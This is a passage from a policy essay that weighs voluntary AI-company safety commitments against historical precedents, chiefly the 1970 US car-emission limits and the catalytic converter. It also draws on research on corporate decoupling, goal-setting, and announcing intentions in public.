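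They also discuss an industry programme that seems to have worked. American nuclear power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspected plants and could pass its findings to the government regulator. Few companies belonged to it, they hardly competed with one another, and the regulator could shut a plant down. AI companies are also few, but they compete fiercely and no regulator backs their frameworks in the same way.

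### The car-emission limits of 1970

In the United States, Congress once demanded a safety technology before anyone could mass-produce it. Until 1970, federal officials had limited car pollution only as far as existing technology allowed. A cabinet secretary complained in 1967 that the technology tended to "meander along until some sort of regulation took it by the hand". In 1969 the government sued the four largest carmakers for conspiring to delay the technology. The complaint and the lawsuit are both described in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), a D.C. Circuit judgment in a later case about the new limits.

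The Clean Air Act of 1970 required carmakers to cut emissions of hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide by 90% in their 1975 models, and to make a similar cut in nitrogen oxides a year later. The act didn't specify how. The National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006) calls this a technology-forcing standard, which it defines as a limit that companies can meet only with technology that works in experiments but is not yet in wide commercial use.

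Congress knew it might be asking too much, so the act contained an escape clause. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could postpone the limits for one year, but only if a delay was essential to the public interest, the carmakers had made every effort in good faith and shown that the technology was not available, and a study by the National Academy of Sciences did not contradict them. Unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, which could invoke their escape clauses on their own judgement, a carmaker had to persuade a regulator, in public and with data.

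Five companies applied for a delay in 1972. The EPA had results from about 500 test cars. Only one had met the limits, and none had been driven the 50,000 miles for which the limits had to hold. The agency refused anyway because it predicted the technology would be ready in time. In February 1973 the court sent the decision back, mainly because it thought wrongly refusing a delay could do more damage than wrongly granting one.

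That April the EPA's administrator, William Ruckelshaus, granted the extra year but set interim limits. The table, based on the Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension* (1973), shows these limits in grams per mile.

| | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide |
|---|---|---|
| Cars with no controls | 8.7 | 87 |
| Federal limit for 1974 | 3.0 | 28 |
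| Original limit for 1975 | 0.41 | 3.4 |
| Interim limit for 1975 | 1.5 | 15 |
| Interim limit for 1975, California | 0.9 | 9 |

Time reported that the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader called this "capitulation to the domestic auto industry", while the carmakers thought the interim limits were too strict.

Ruckelshaus expected most cars sold outside California to meet the interim limits without a catalytic converter, a device in the exhaust that turns pollutants into less harmful gases. He required converters in California, about a tenth of the market, so that the companies could learn to make them. But according to the National Research Council, the share of new cars with converters rose from zero in 1974 to more than 80% in 1975. The companies probably also had commercial reasons, because their earlier engine adjustments made cars run worse and burn more fuel.

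They still took much longer to meet the full limits than Congress had wanted. *Milestones*, the EPA's timeline, records that Congress postponed the limits in 1974 and again in 1977, when it also relaxed the nitrogen oxide limit from 0.4 to 1 gram per mile. Cars first met the amended limits in 1981, with a better converter that dealt with all three pollutants. The Environmental Law Reporter's *The Clean Air Act Amendments of 1977* (1977) judged that the 1970 deadlines had "proved unrealistic in many respects".

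The companies missed the original deadline by six years, but they put converters in most new cars within five years of the law. This is good evidence for the forcing-function argument, at least for demands that come from a government. The EPA claims that its standards "directly sparked" the converter's development. Live Science's *California declared war on smog in the 1970s* gives more of the credit to California, which set its own standards, but both explanations involve a legal limit. The years before 1970, when officials waited for the technology to arrive, also suggest that waiting works poorly.

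A company could be fined up to $10,000 for each car that broke the rules, according to the notes to the statute on govinfo, the government's legal archive. A company that sold 100,000 such cars could have faced a fine of up to $1 billion, a thousand times the maximum that California's SB 53 sets for a single violation today. In theory the EPA could also have stopped the companies from selling cars at all, but the court pointed out that no government would do this to an industry on which about one job in seven depended.

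The carmakers therefore had good reason to expect that Congress would give way if they all failed, and it did. But they could not change the limits themselves, whereas Anthropic needed nobody's permission to remove its pause pledge. The carmakers had to ask for each delay, and each time they were left with interim limits stricter than the ones before the law.

The court also noticed that relaxing a rule at the last minute could hurt a company that had prepared to meet it. Ford seemed to be ahead of General Motors in developing converters, and the early ones made cars less pleasant to drive. If the government eased the limits after Ford had retooled its factories, Ford would be stuck with worse cars than its slower rival. An AI company that spends heavily on safeguards could face a similar disadvantage if its competitors obtain a late exemption. The possibility of an exemption therefore gives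 the least careful company a reason to delay and the most careful one a reason to want firm rules.

AI regulators would find it harder to copy this success. Testers can measure exhaust emissions, and engineers had already built working prototypes of converters. Some AI safeguards were at a similar stage when companies promised them, but nobody has a prototype of a method that reliably controls an AI system much more capable than people. The EPA could also learn from converter suppliers, who had a commercial reason to say that the limits were achievable, and it subpoenaed their test results. The historian Lee Vinsel, in *Establishing the State of the Art*, describes how the agency produced its own technical knowledge through assessments and hearings between 1972 and 1975. In AI, the companies that a regulator would have to question still hold most of this knowledge.

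### Talk that runs ahead of action

The law bound carmakers to the limits whether or not they believed in them. With a voluntary promise, much depends on what happens inside the company after it announces something it can't yet do. Lars Thøger Christensen, Mette Morsing and Ole Thyssen considered this in *CSR as Aspirational Talk* (2013), where CSR stands for corporate social responsibility.

Christensen and colleagues argue that it can be useful for a company's words to be better than its conduct, though people usually call this hypocrisy. An announced ideal gives managers something to live up to, and it gives employees and critics words to quote back at the company. Companies that could talk only about what they had already achieved might aim lower. This is a more general form of the case for publishing first. But the paper is theoretical and has no data, and Christensen and colleagues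 argue only that such talk can bring about change.

Older research suggests that adopting a policy often doesn't change what an organisation does. In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt many formal policies because outsiders expect them to, then keep those policies separate from their daily work to avoid disrupting it. Sociologists call this decoupling. In 1994 James Westphal and Edward Zajac reported a clear example from a study of 570 of the largest American companies over two decades. Many had announced plans that tied executives' pay to long-term performance, but a substantial number then made little or no use of them. This was more common at companies with powerful chief executives.

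Patrick Haack and colleagues studied banks that had signed a set of environmental and social rules for financing large projects. They suggested in 2012 that decoupling, or making a commitment without acting on it, may be only a stage. A bank that signs for show can end up keeping its promise because campaigners and its own staff take it seriously. Their evidence came largely from interviews, which can show how this happens but not how often.

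Anthropic put a senior officer in charge of its policy, while xAI's framework didn't specify who would act on it. A promise is probably more likely to change a company if someone there has the responsibility and authority to carry it out.

AI companies may be more open to this kind of pressure than most, because many of their employees worry about the dangers of AI and took the job partly for that reason. These employees can quote the policy in meetings and can easily find work elsewhere. But Westphal and Zajac's finding about powerful chief executives is less encouraging, because founders control several of the leading AI companies. On balance, this research supports publishing early only if a company also changes who makes the decisions.

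### Hard goals

Karnofsky's advice to choose goals that are "ambitious but achievable" fits a well-established finding in psychology. In 2002, Edwin Locke and Gary Latham summarised 35 years of research on more than 40,000 people and over 100 kinds of task. People with specific, difficult goals did better than people told to do their best. The advantage ranged from 0.42 to 0.80 standard deviations across several meta-analyses. In the middle of that range, the average person with a specific, difficult goal would outperform about 73% of those told to do their best.

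People generally did better the harder the goal was, until they reached the limits of their ability or stopped being committed to it. Locke and Latham's findings therefore support the second half of Karnofsky's rule, but they are also a reason not to choose goals that are merely comfortable. A company that promises only what it already knows how to do gives up most of the benefit of a harder goal.

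The advantage was smaller for complex tasks. When people did not yet know how to do something, a demanding target for results could make them do worse, because they worried about the result instead of looking for a method. They did better with a learning goal, such as finding a certain number of ways to solve the problem. This distinction applies fairly well to AI safety. Amodei's promise that a model would never give dangerous help was a target for results, whereas Anthropic's later goal of starting a few "moonshot" security projects is closer to a learning goal.

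Goals can also tempt people to cheat. In a 2004 experiment, Maurice Schweitzer, Lisa Ordóñez and Bambi Douma asked people to make words from jumbled letters and report their own scores. Those who missed a goal were more likely to overstate their results than those asked only to do their best, especially if they missed it narrowly. AI companies also mostly assess their own work, and their results are much harder to check than a list of words.

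These experiments tested individuals and small groups, usually on tasks with a clear score. An AI company has thousands of employees with conflicting aims, and a goal that motivates the security team may look like an obstacle to the sales team. The findings are better evidence about how a company should word a goal than about whether it will keep one that costs it money.

### Announced goals

Peter Gollwitzer and three colleagues found a reason to keep goals private. Their 2009 paper, *When Intentions Go Public*, reports four small experiments, mostly with students who wanted to enter a profession such as law. The students wrote down what they intended to do to reach that goal. The experimenter read some students' intentions in front of them and ignored those of the others. Students whose intentions had been read then did less to act on them, both over the following week and when given the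 chance to work on legal problems in the laboratory.

The effect appeared only in students who were strongly committed to the profession. In the fourth experiment, students felt closer to being lawyers once somebody had taken notice of their intention. Gollwitzer and colleagues concluded that recognition can give people part of the satisfaction they would otherwise have to work for.

Direct replications are hard to find, and related studies suggest the opposite. In a 1989 experiment with 190 college students, John Hollenbeck, Charles Williams and Howard Klein found that people were more committed to difficult goals when they had made them public. In 2016 Benjamin Harkin and colleagues combined 138 experiments with nearly 20,000 participants and found that tracking their progress helped people reach their goals, and helped more when they reported their results or made them public.

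These results may be compatible. Gollwitzer's students got recognition for an intention, and nobody was going to check what they did next. In the other studies, people had a definite goal or had to report their progress. If that explains the difference, an announcement does little good by itself and may do some harm, while regular public progress reports help.

Gollwitzer's result is about individuals, so it shouldn't be applied directly to a company. But an executive who has been applauded at a summit for a safety framework may feel that the hard part is over. Harkin's result is easier to apply, and it supports keeping public progress logs like the one Anthropic keeps for its Frontier Safety Roadmap.
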